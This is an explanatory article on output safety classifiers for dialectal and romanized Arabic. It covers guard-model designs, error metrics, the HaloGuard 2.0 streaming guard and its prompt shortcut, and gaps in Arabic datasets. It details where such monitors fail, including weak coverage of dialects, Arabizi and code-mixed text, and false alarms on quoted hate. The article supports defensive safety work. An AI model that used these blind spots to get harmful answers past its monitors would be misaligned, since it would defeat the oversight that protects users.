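# Output safety classifiers for dialectal and romanized text in under-resourced languages

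## Output classifiers, dialects and romanized writing

An output safety classifier, or output monitor, is a model that judges whether another model's answer breaks a safety policy. Companies that run chat assistants place one between the language model and the user to catch unsafe answers that the model's own training fails to prevent. Most of these classifiers were trained on English and other standard written languages. But many people write in the dialect they speak at home, spell their language in Latin letters, or mix two languages in one sentence, and an assistant will often reply the same way. A classifier that works well on standard English may work badly on those replies. Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from the older field of offensive language detection on social media, where a large part of the work concerns Arabic.

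### Where the classifier sits

The user sends a request, the language model writes an answer, and the classifier scores the two together. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open classifier of this kind that returns only a probability of harm. The application may then stop the answer, replace the rest of it with something safe, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer.

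An output classifier labels the answer, but it needs the request as context, since "here is the recipe" means one thing after a question about soup and another after a question about explosives. A refusal is safe even when it replies to a harmful request, such as one for arson techniques. A harmless request can also lead to a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making the poison. A filter that checks only requests would miss that answer.

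*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) formally defines the task as deciding whether an answer y to a request x is harmful. The classifier outputs the probability that y is harmful, and the operator sets the threshold above which an answer counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

Chat services show text as the model produces it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A classifier that waits for the full answer either flags harmful text after the user has read it or makes the user wait. A streaming classifier instead scores each token as it arrives. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the answer when a single token scores at least 0.975, or when two in a row each score at least 0.70. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that gradually become harmful.

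A classifier can also score well while making little use of the answer. In the first set of training data that Lenin and colleagues built, about 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the request alone was usually enough to guess the label. They tested for this shortcut with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. A classifier trained in the usual way got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Further training on 106,043 answers that targeted its mistakes raised its average F1 (explained below) on six English benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

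### Two common designs

The smaller design is a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a language model that processes a whole text at once and turns it into numbers, but does not generate text. Developers add a small layer that converts those numbers into a probability for each label, then fine-tune the whole model by continuing its training on labelled examples.

The other design is the guard model, a language model trained to label requests, answers or both as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, set the pattern. The model's input has four parts: a list of numbered policy categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as the score. Because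 the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it by rewriting the text, without retraining the model.

That flexibility takes time and computing power. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared an encoder of 0.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) with guard models of 7 to 27 billion. The encoder handled up to 16 times as many texts in the same time. It came within 1.7 F1 points of the best guard model on requests and had the second-best average on answers. For well-resourced English, then, using a larger model improves accuracy fairly little.

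Developers also combine the designs. HaloGuard 2.0 adds a token-scoring layer to a small language model, so it doesn't need to write a verdict. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes an Arabic-English filter for model answers with several versions, one built on an encoder and others on language models of 2 and 4 billion parameters.

For Arabic dialects, *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned MARBERTv2, an encoder originally trained on about a billion dialectal tweets, with four general language models that were given only 14 examples in their instructions. The encoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.95, and the language models reached 0.70 to 0.74. This is not quite a comparison of the two designs, because none of the four language models was a trained guard model. The texts were also requests, not answers. A much simpler classifier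 based on counts of words and letter sequences scored 0.93, which suggests that most of the labels in this data can be predicted from vocabulary alone.

### Standard Arabic and everyday Arabic

*ArabicDialectHub* (Lahlou, 2026) puts the number of Arabic speakers at more than 400 million, but they do not all speak the same variety. A variety here is any form of a language treated as a unit: a standard language, a regional dialect or a romanized form. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written Arabic that all Arab countries share. It has no native speakers; people learn it at school and encounter it in news, books and official papers. At home they speak a dialect, and linguists usually group these dialects by region, for example as Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and North African. Linguists call this use of separate formal and everyday varieties diglossia.

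Arabic varieties differ in vocabulary and meaning as well as accent. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues, 2026) cites an average vocabulary similarity of only 25.8% between pairs of varieties in a large set of parallel translations. Beirut, Rabat and Cairo each have their own word for "bus". Some words are spelled the same but differ in meaning. For example, *nktb* means "we write" in MSA and Cairo but "I write" in Rabat and Tunis. Moroccan Arabic is especially far from the rest and contains a good deal of Berber, French and Spanish.

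The form of a language can cause software errors by itself, even when the content stays the same. Abo Mokh and colleagues trained a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other, only on sentences in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). It analysed 83.2% of the units correctly in MSA and 67.4% in translations of the same sentences into five city dialects. Training on all five dialects together raised the dialect figure to 87.0%. These figures do not apply to safety classifiers, because the test sentences were short travel phrases and the task was grammatical analysis.

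*Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (Alhafni, Al-Towaity and colleagues, 2024) uses a harmless template, "in [city] we say", that makes the differences easy to see. The table adds two illustrative versions in Arabizi, an informal romanized Arabic that uses digits for some sounds.

| Variety | "In Cairo we say" or "In Rabat we say" | The word for "we say" |
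|---|---|---|
| MSA | في القاهرة نقول | نقول (*naqul*) |
| Egyptian | في القاهرة بنقول | بنقول (*bin'ul*) |
| Moroccan | في الرباط كنقولو | كنقولو (*kanqulu*) |
| Egyptian in Arabizi | fi el qahera ben2ol | ben2ol |
| Moroccan in Arabizi | f rbat kan9olo | kan9olo |

The 2 and the 9 stand for the same Arabic letter, which the two countries pronounce differently. The spellings follow those that Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) collected in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* for related forms of the verb, such as Egyptian *bet2ol* and Moroccan *9al*. Other writers would spell both lines differently, since neither Arabizi nor the dialects in Arabic script have a standard spelling. A short text may also give no sign of its variety. For example, the word for "we say" in Doha looks the same as the Standard Arabic word.

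Which variety people write in depends on the platform and the subject. *Digital diglossia* (Al Hussen and Shormani, 2026) classified 10,000 posts from public pages, half from X and half from Facebook. Standard Arabic made up 60.7% of the posts on X, while 55.4% of those on Facebook were colloquial. Posts about politics were mostly in standard Arabic on both platforms, but 98% of the Facebook posts in the "fun" category were colloquial. The overall split depends heavily on the choice of pages, which included large broadcasters and a few pages that post almost entirely in dialect. The study also excluded personal pages and dropped about 13% of the collected posts as hard or ambiguous. Private messages and conversations with chatbots are probably more colloquial than these posts, but the study has no data on them.

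### Romanized, mixed and under-resourced text

Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters when it is normally written in another script. Scholars romanize Arabic with exact schemes that assign one Latin character to each Arabic character. In Arabizi, an informal romanization of Arabic, people spell words by sound and habit. According to *MANorm* (2022), Arabizi spread in Morocco with text messaging in the early 2000s, when phones had no Arabic keypad and some could not display Arabic script.

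People still write in Arabizi, although phones have long supported Arabic script. Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in the summer of 2025. Ten respondents in Egypt had given up Arabizi, against one or none in each of the other four countries in the comparison (Algeria, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia). Use was falling overall, but in each of those four countries a handful of people said they used it much more than when they first began texting. Many found it faster to type, or easier when switching between Arabic and another language. Others needed it to write to people who cannot read Arabic script. The researchers recruited through social media and academic mailing lists, so the counts are weak evidence about whole populations, but they are enough to show that moderation systems still need to handle Arabizi.

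Code-mixing means using words from two or more languages in one sentence, and researchers on Arabic also apply the term to mixtures of Modern Standard Arabic and dialect. One post in Al Hussen and Shormani's collection discusses technology and education in standard Arabic but uses the everyday word *bas* for "but". They labeled the post as standard because most of its features were. A label for a whole post therefore hides some of the mixing inside it.

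An under-resourced language has little text, labelled data or software relative to its number of speakers. Even a variety with tens of millions of speakers can qualify, as Arabic dialects do, although Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is fairly well resourced. Safety tools have been developed mainly for better-resourced languages. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic models, notes that most existing moderation systems target English output. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the third version of Meta's Llama Guard extended coverage beyond English to French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

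### How to count a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. A table of its right and wrong verdicts, a confusion matrix, might look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Most of the usual measures come straight from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
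|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged answers that are harmful | 80 / 125 = 0.64 |
| Recall | share of harmful answers that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Miss rate | share of harmful answers that it passes as safe | 20 / 100 = 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless answers that it flags | 45 / 900 = 0.05 |
| F1, harmful class | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.71 |
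| F1, harmless class | the same formula, with "harmless" as the target | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | plain average of the two F1 scores | 0.84 |

Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, although one is nine times the size of the other. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 93.5% here, but a classifier that flagged nothing would reach 90%. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful answers are. If one answer in a hundred were harmful instead of one in ten, the same miss rate and false-positive rate would give 80 correct flags and 495 false ones in 10,000 answers, and precision would drop to 0.14.

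AUC (the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate) is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on a single threshold. Chance is 0.5. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The classifier ranked 68,400 of them correctly, flagging the harmful answer and passing the harmless one, and did the reverse in 900. It gave both answers the same verdict in the other 20,700, so only the underlying scores could rank them. Counting each of these ties as half gives an AUC of 0.875, but the true value could lie between 0.76 and 0.99. A high AUC means that some threshold would separate the two groups well, though the operator may not have chosen that threshold.

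Kappa measures agreement between annotators, the people who label the data, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. If the same matrix recorded the labels of two annotators, one in the rows and one in the columns, they would agree on 93.5% of the answers. But the first would call 10% harmful and the second 12.5%, so they would agree on 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 80% even if each assigned labels at random in those proportions. Kappa is therefore (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.68. When Zaghouani and colleagues compared an automatic judge of model answers with a human annotator, the two agreed 77.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.44.

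### From abusive tweets to model answers

Work on Arabic began with detecting toxic language in what people write about each other. Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023), in *Toxic language detection*, found 54 available Arabic datasets of toxic language. The earliest dates from 2015, 12 came out in 2021 and 17 in 2022, and more than half drew on Twitter. Zaghouani and colleagues credit Mubarak and colleagues with pioneering abusive-language detection on Arabic social media in 2017. A Levantine hate-speech dataset followed in 2019, and shared competitions in 2020 and 2022. In December 2023, Inan and colleagues argued that existing moderation tools did not suit chat assistants, because they did not distinguish users' requests from assistants' answers and each enforced one fixed policy. Many more guard models followed, mostly for English. Arabic safety datasets designed for language models appeared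 in 2025, and FanarGuard, which scores answers in Arabic and English, came out that November. ArabicDialectSafety followed in 2026 with 24,051 texts labelled by hand for both dialect and safety, but these are requests to a model, not its answers.

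## Offensive language and harmful answers are different targets

Most labels in the older social media datasets record whether a text insults or attacks someone. An output classifier mainly has to stop answers that help someone do harm, and those answers can be polite. Developers who want to reuse these datasets therefore need to know what the labels mean.

### Four kinds of unwanted text

Mubarak, Rashed and colleagues (2020), in *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter*, labelled 10,000 Arabic tweets. They called a tweet offensive if it contained an explicit or implicit insult or attack on other people, or inappropriate language. This definition covers animal names, curses, insults to someone's family, and threats such as a call to burn the opposition's offices. They found 1,915 offensive tweets, of which 225 were also vulgar, meaning they contained profanity. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic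 Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) uses a looser definition, which counts content as offensive if it causes discomfort.

Hate speech is offensive language aimed at a group because of a trait its members share. Datasets differ on which traits count. Mubarak and colleagues included political affiliation and support for a sports club, because fans rarely change clubs and rival fans have often turned violent. By this definition, 506 of their tweets were hate speech. *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022) also counts disability and social class, and 30% of its 4,463 offensive tweets are labeled hate speech. *Define Your Terms* (2024) collects the definitions behind several datasets, one of which excludes blasphemy, defamation and incitement to terrorism. An assistant that wrote such incitement would break almost any safety policy, so a "not hate" label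 does not show that a text is safe.

Harmful assistance is content that helps someone cause harm. *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic language models, counts an answer as unsafe if it contains actionable, detailed or enabling information that a malicious user could exploit. An answer that discourages the user or is too general to be useful counts as safe. A separate "controversial" label covers answers whose harm depends on the user's intent or the context. This definition does not depend on tone. Lenin and colleagues state explicitly that HaloGuard 2.0's policy treats a rude answer as safe if it gives no practical help with anything harmful.

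An answer can also breach a community's cultural norms, even if it insults nobody and helps with nothing dangerous. FanarGuard gives answers a separate score for such breaches.

Five constructed examples show how the definitions come apart.

| Constructed text | Which definition it meets | What could mislead a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One friend to another: "Where have you been, you donkey? I missed you!" | None | The animal name |
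| "Anyone who writes 'villagers are filth' should be ashamed." | None | The quoted insult |
| An assistant: "Happy to help! To read your neighbour's email without her knowing, start by…", followed by working steps | Harmful assistance | The friendly tone |
| An assistant: "Sorry, I can't help you read your neighbour's email without her knowing." | None | The repeated request |
| An assistant, asked for a dish to break the Ramadan fast: "Try lamb in red wine." | Breach of a cultural norm | It looks like any other recipe |

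Linguists call the first example mock impoliteness. Friends trade rude jokes to show that they are close, and the joke works only if the hearer takes it that way. Mubarak and colleagues therefore judged tweets by the writer's intention. They list seven kinds of tweet that contain insulting words but still count as clean, including jokes, advice not to call a friend a pig, complaints about one's own dirty tongue, and abuse directed at a football. This reasoning applies only partly to chatbots. An assistant has no friendship with its user, so calling the user a donkey would not show closeness, though an assistant might properly write the same line in a short story or a translation.

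Judging a quoted insult correctly requires distinguishing between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could do this with hateful statements and experts' replies to them. GPT-4, the most accurate model in the test, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. When asked whether a text was hateful, it flagged 8.9% of the replies. Perspective, a widely used moderation service, flagged 20% based on its toxicity score. Mistaking mention for use seems to cause many of these false alarms. In a pooled set of replies to hate and to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had made that mistake and 4.5% of the others.

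Those models are long out of date, but newer ones make the same error. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) evaluated three recent guard models on hate-speech test cases in eleven languages. The smallest, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, flagged about 65% of the counter-speech, meaning texts that quote or refer to hate to reject it. The paper also checked whether the guards scored hateful statements without slurs or profanity higher than harmless texts that resemble hate. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, all three had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.59, close to chance.

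The guards were built to judge requests to an assistant, not to moderate hate speech, so these results are not a fair test of them. The results do show that a guard model can't simply replace a hate-speech detector. Sabadin and colleagues argue more broadly that classifiers should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains. All three authors work for or advise a company that develops detectors of that kind.

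The two answers about the neighbour's email share most of their words, but only one gives usable steps. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures how often open models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali, counts a warning followed by real instructions as complying. A refusal that adds only harmless alternatives is still a refusal. If the model declines but then offers "general principles", the answer counts as complying only when those principles are concrete enough to advance the request. A language model assigned the labels, but its own safety layer stopped it from judging 34 of the 800 answers, and those had to be labelled by hand.

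### Judging a request and judging an answer

Developers can't copy a request's label to its answer, because that label describes what the user seems to want, not what the user got. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 55.2% of the answers came from the pool of harmful requests, but only 30.2% of all the answers were unsafe.

The training data has to differ too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) describes a guard that classifies requests and is trained on pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and similar wording, and differ only in the user's intent or the framing. For answers, the corresponding pair is two replies to the same request, only one of which gives dangerous help.

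Judging answers can be much harder than judging requests. On WildGuardTest, an English benchmark with labels for both, the small version of HaloGuard 1.0 reached an F1 of 95.9 on requests, while HaloGuard 2.0 reached 71.9 on answers. F1 depends on how common harmful items are, but that can't explain the whole gap. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of the harmful answers, and a classifier that misses more than about 8% of harmful items can't reach an F1 of 95.9, however common those items are.

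In other cases the F1 scores are misleading. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of guard models from Ant Group that check text and images against whatever policy the operator supplies. It reports separate results for requests and answers on two multilingual benchmarks, PolyGuardPrompts (conversations with an assistant in 17 languages) and RTP-LX (toxic language). The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.887 on requests and 0.899 on answers, so it seems slightly better at classifying answers.

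The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out what lies behind those averages. If p is the share of harmful items, then

1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)].

The first term in the brackets represents missed items and the second represents false alarms. For the answers in PolyGuardPrompts, 0.0626 = p × (0.1245 + 0.2297), so about 18% of them are harmful. The same numbers also give the false-positive rate.

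| Benchmark | Text judged | Harmful share (calculated) | F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | Requests | 43% | 0.88 | 11% | 10% |
| PolyGuardPrompts | Answers | 18% | 0.83 | 12% | 5% |
| RTP-LX | Requests | 75% | 0.89 | 14% | 19% |
| RTP-LX | Answers | 95% | 0.97 | 2% | over 80% |

On PolyGuardPrompts, the model has a lower F1 on answers than on requests because harmful answers are rarer than harmful requests. It misses about the same share of harmful items in both cases, and it flags harmless answers half as often as harmless requests.

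Almost every answer in RTP-LX is harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.973, slightly more than SingGuard's 0.966. Another guard model, GraniteGuardian, got the best score in the comparison by flagging nearly everything. The RTP-LX score for answers is therefore weak evidence of whether SingGuard can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. According to Lenin and colleagues, RTP-LX also measures the toxicity of stand-alone utterances such as insults and slurs, so they left it out of their own tests. Only the PolyGuardPrompts results are informative about harmful assistance.

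### Finding where the harm begins

A streaming classifier has to classify an answer before it is complete, so it must detect where harm begins as well as whether there is any. Lenin and colleagues define this point, the onset, as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer repeats the question, adds a warning and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is at the start of the procedure.

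During training, the onset turns an answer's single label into a label for each token. Tokens before the onset are labeled safe, and all later ones unsafe. Mistakes within 16 tokens of the onset are weighted three to five times as heavily as others, because those tokens determine when the classifier reacts.

HaloGuard 2.0 first reads the user's request and a short description of the policy, without scoring either. Each time the assistant produces a token, the guard updates its internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers that reflects everything up to that point. A final layer converts the list into the probability that the answer so far is unsafe.

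The guard's thresholds are 0.975 for one token and 0.70 for two in a row. If the first six scores are 0.05, 0.12, 0.74, 0.41, 0.78 and 0.83, the guard fires at the sixth token because the last two scores are both above 0.70. The earlier 0.74 has no effect because the scores on either side of it are low. If a very short answer scored 0.30 and then 0.98, the guard would fire at the second token. The verdict is final even if later scores fall.

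By the time the classifier fires, the user has already seen everything since the harmful content began. If operators can't accept this for the most severe harms, Lenin and colleagues advise them to hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

### The prompt shortcut

After its first training phase, HaloGuard 2.0 based its classifications mostly on the request rather than the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe, and the result counted as correct only if the model flagged the harmful answer alone.

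| Result of the first-phase guard | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Fired on the harmful answer only (correct) | 13.9% |
| Fired on both | 45.8% |
| Fired on neither | 40.4% |
| Fired on the safe answer only | 0% |

The guard therefore treated the two answers alike in 86% of the pairs. On the harmful answers, it first fired a median of 40 tokens before the harm began, so it usually can't have been reacting to the harmful passage.

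This happened because only 2.2% of the unsafe answers in the training data began with any safe text. The models that wrote them tended to comply immediately, so the text after the opening was of little extra use to the guard.

To correct this, the researchers sorted the guard's mistakes into types and had a language model write new answers for each. The types included harmless uses of words such as "coke" for the drink, and answers that refuse at first and then comply. In one early attempt, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat entire topics as safe. In another, different models wrote the safe and the harmful answers. The share of correct pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16. The guard had probably learned,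 in part, to recognize each model's style.

In the final version, a single model wrote both answers to each request, with similar vocabulary and length. Of the harmful answers, 51.2% opened with a safe passage. The safe and harmful parts were generated separately, so the exact point where the harmful part began was known. A separate judge checked both labels.

Further training on these pairs was not enough. In an earlier round, a guard trained this way scored 69.1 on the English benchmarks, down from 72.8 before the training. It had largely stopped using the shortcut, but the scores it gave answers were so close together that no single threshold separated safe from harmful answers as well as before. The researchers solved this by setting each parameter of the released model to the midpoint between its values in the guards from before and after the training. This restored the spread of the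 scores and kept most of the correction, and F1 reached 83.6.

Averaging also brought back some of the original problem. In another comparison from an earlier round, the corrected guard alone had 72.6% recall on the onset test, against 47.6% for the equal average, although the average had a higher F1 (81.0 against 76.3). Lenin and colleagues give no pair score for the model they released, so it is unclear how much of the shortcut remains.

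The 83.6 is probably somewhat too high as well, because some of the mistakes that shaped the new training data came from the same six benchmarks that produced the score. The researchers kept the test items and near copies of them out of the training data. They also chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other, which gave 83.3, but that check doesn't cover the choice of training examples.

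### The multilingual version

For other languages, Lenin and colleagues trained a second guard on 1,055,192 answers in 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. Each answer has one label, and the data doesn't mark where harm begins in non-English answers. Training therefore treats every harmful non-English answer as harmful from its first token, the same pattern that led the English guard to learn its shortcut. They publish no pair test for this version. The second guard flags an answer only after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't catch a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

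The guard's F1 on the answers in PolyGuardPrompts is 83.1, five points above the best competitor on the same labels. However, the researchers used the guard's failures on this benchmark as seeds for new training examples, and this corrective phase raised F1 from 64.9 to 83.1. The broader training set shares no request-answer pair with the benchmark, but they report no result on a second multilingual benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the gain is general. The five-point lead is therefore weak evidence that this guard is better than its competitors.

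The average also combines very different F1 scores: 87.1 for English, 82.7 for Arabic and only 64.2 for Hindi, where the guard missed 22.2% of the harmful answers. There are no separate figures for Arabic dialects. Each training example is in a single language, so Lenin and colleagues warn that the guard only partly covers code-mixed text.

### Which labels can be reused

Hate-speech labels are the easiest to reuse, because most safety policies also forbid hateful answers. Developers still have to check which groups the dataset's definition of hate speech covers, since few policies would treat an insult to a football club's fans as hate speech. They also need to check how the dataset labels hate speech quoted in order to condemn it. Labels for offensive or vulgar language are useful if the operator wants the assistant to be civil, but they don't identify answers that give dangerous help.

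The tweets that contain insulting words but count as clean may be more valuable than the offensive ones, because jokes, quotations and condemnations in real dialect are good for testing whether an output classifier raises false alarms.

The "clean" label must not be treated as "safe", because it means only that a text insults nobody. Polite instructions for reading a neighbour's email without permission would be labelled "clean". A classifier trained to treat the two labels as equivalent would let such answers through, even though blocking them is its main purpose.

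Labels on requests don't carry over to answers either, but the requests are still useful. Developers could generate a safe and a harmful answer to each dialectal request in ArabicDialectSafety to build the kind of pairs that HaloGuard 2.0 needed. Speakers of the dialect would then have to label from scratch whether each answer gives real help with something harmful, where that help begins, and, if the policy covers local norms, whether the answer breaches one.

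## How scarce Arabic data is and what it leaves out

Arabic has a fair amount of labelled toxic-language data. Bensalem and colleagues found 54 datasets in a search that ended in October 2023, and most hold between 1,000 and 50,000 examples, about as many as comparable English datasets. But a developer who wants a classifier for Arabic dialects can still run short of four things: usable labels, coverage of dialects, variety of sources, and unlabelled text for pretraining. Each shortage needs a different remedy. For example, labelling another 10,000 tweets provides more labels but doesn't make the sources more varied.

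### Four shortages

Usable labels are scarcer than one would expect from 54 datasets. Eight of the datasets contain only post IDs, so the text disappears once a user deletes a post. Half of the 54 have no fixed split between training and test data, which makes it hard to compare classifiers. Four published datasets don't match the papers that describe them, and in one of these even the labels are different. Fifteen papers don't report how well annotators agreed, and only 11 projects published their annotation instructions.

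In 2023, no Arabic dataset marked the words that make a text toxic or graded how severe the toxicity was. Few included veiled insults, and only two labelled counter-speech or sympathetic comments.

Dialects are the next gap. The table counts the 54 datasets by the variety they contain.

| Variety | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Mixed or unspecified dialects | 37 |
| Algerian | 5 |
| Levantine | 3 |
| Gulf, including Saudi | 3 |
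| Egyptian | 2 |
| Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) only | 2 |
| Moroccan | 1 |
| Tunisian | 1 |

No dataset concentrates on Iraqi, Yemeni, Sudanese or Libyan Arabic. The mixed datasets may contain these dialects, but only six of the 54 datasets record the language or dialect of each text, so most can't be used to calculate a separate score for each dialect. Almost 60% of the papers don't mention whether the annotators knew the dialects they were labelling. Few datasets contain Arabizi, and most of those that do are Algerian.

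The datasets also come from a narrow range of sources, mainly Twitter, followed by Facebook and YouTube. Instagram and Reddit appear once each. None of the datasets contains answers from a chat assistant. The closest is a set of 160,552 unfinished sentences, each of which names a social group and an everyday action, then gives a reason with one word missing. Language models asked to fill in that word often produced stereotypes or insults, but a one-word completion is very different from several paragraphs of advice.

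Unlabelled text is the most unevenly distributed of the four. The 2023 version of OSCAR, a collection of web pages for training language models, had 25,012,116 items in Arabic and 3,958 in Egyptian Arabic, a ratio of about 6,300 to 1. The general Arabic part probably includes some Egyptian text, so the true ratio is likely smaller. Developers can partly make up for the shortage with social media text, such as the billion dialectal tweets used to train MARBERTv2. But tweets contain few long explanations, which make up most of a chat assistant's output.

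### Competitions on tweets

Much of the progress on Arabic came through shared tasks, in which organizers release labelled training data and then score every team on the same hidden test data. Two single-dialect corpora came out shortly before the main competitions.

| Data | Year | Size | Source | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine corpus | 2019 | 5,846 | Twitter | Clean, abusive or hate |
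| Tunisian corpus | 2019 | 6,024 | Facebook, YouTube | Clean, abusive or hate |
| SemEval-2020, Arabic part | 2020 | 10,000 | Twitter | Offensive or not |
| OSACT 2020 | 2020 | 10,000 | Twitter | Offensive or not; hate or not |
| OSACT 2022 | 2022 | 12,698 | Twitter | Offensive or not; hate or not; type of hate |

Both 2020 competitions used versions of the tweet collection by Mubarak and colleagues, so they aren't independent evidence. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) reports that 53 teams took part in the Arabic part. The best team reached a macro-F1 of 0.902 with a fine-tuned encoder that also received the meanings of emojis as text. Labeling every tweet harmless would have scored 0.444.

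The score of 0.90 applies only to the kind of tweet that the organizers selected. Offensive posts are fairly rare, so labelling a random sample would waste much of the annotators' time. The collectors therefore kept only tweets with at least two vocative particles. People often use the Arabic particle *yā*, which works like the "O" in "O coward", when they insult someone directly. About 20% of the selected tweets were offensive. Insults about someone who isn't being addressed are less likely to contain the particle twice, so the data probably has too few of them.

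### How keyword sampling inflates scores

Selecting test texts by keyword can inflate a classifier's score. The test set leaves out offensive texts without the keywords, so the ones the classifier would miss aren't counted. Offensive texts are also more common in the test set than in reality, which raises precision.

Suppose 2% of all messages are offensive and 30% of those contain a word from the search list. A classifier trained on messages with those words catches 90% of the offensive messages that contain one and 50% of those that don't. It also flags 3% of harmless messages.

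| Test data | Offensive share | Recall | Precision | F1, offensive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only messages with a listed word | 20% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Messages with and without listed words | 20% | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| All messages as they really occur | 2% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The classifier is the same in every row. More training data from the same search would raise the score in the top row but might not improve results on messages without a listed word.

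The other languages in SemEval-2020 give some indirect evidence that this happens in practice. The Turkish organizers collected tweets that contained frequent Turkish words and did not filter for offence. About 20% of the test tweets were offensive, as in Arabic, but the best score was only 0.826, even with a training set four times as large as the Arabic one. Selection in English was stricter than in Arabic. Automatic classifiers picked out the offensive test tweets before people checked them, which favours tweets that are easy to classify automatically, and the best score was 0.920.

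Differences between the datasets complicate the comparison. The Danish organizers also used abusive terms to find part of their data, yet the best Danish score (0.812) was lower than the Turkish one, but the Danish training set had only 384 offensive examples. Annotators agreed less in Turkish (a kappa of 0.76) than in Arabic (0.92), so noisier labels may explain part of the difference in scores. But the selection may itself have raised agreement in Arabic, since a direct curse is easy to recognize.

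The Levantine and Tunisian corpora exclude posts on which the annotators disagreed, so a test on these corpora leaves out many of the hardest cases.

### Requests written for an assistant

Newer Arabic datasets contain requests to a language model instead of social media posts. AraSafe, from 2025, has 12,141 prompts that people typed into a web interface. According to *SalamahBench*, two annotators labelled each prompt independently and then settled their disagreements. Only 1,254 of the prompts, about 10%, are harmful. AraSafe has dialect labels, but a program assigned them, and they distinguish only broad regions.

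ArabicDialectSafety, which Zaghouani and colleagues published in August 2026, is the largest attempt to fill the dialect gap. Its 24,051 prompts cover MSA and the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects. Annotators wrote the prompts themselves over six weeks, starting with harmful requests and then writing harmless ones on the same topics. A colleague checked each prompt, and a team lead decided any cases the two could not settle. About 11% of the prompts needed discussion or the lead's decision.

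Before those discussions, kappa was 0.88 for safe versus unsafe labels, 0.91 for dialect and 0.81 for harm category. The table gives the agreement and number of prompts for each category.

| Category | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 5,219 | 1,342 | 0.89 |
| Fraud and deception | 2,520 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech | 1,347 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 2,495 | 1,395 | 0.82 |
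| Bullying | 2,168 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Harming others | 3,469 | 874 | 0.77 |
| Harassment | 2,001 | 1,221 | 0.72 |

Annotators agreed least where the category definitions overlap. For example, they could not agree whether a prompt about pushing a colleague on the stairs belonged under bullying or harming others.

The missing harmless examples matter more for a classifier than the differences in kappa. The dataset has 2,520 requests for help with fraud but no harmless questions about it, such as how to recognize a forged invoice. A classifier trained on this data may learn that any mention of fraud is unsafe, and the test set can't reveal the mistake because it has no harmless fraud questions either.

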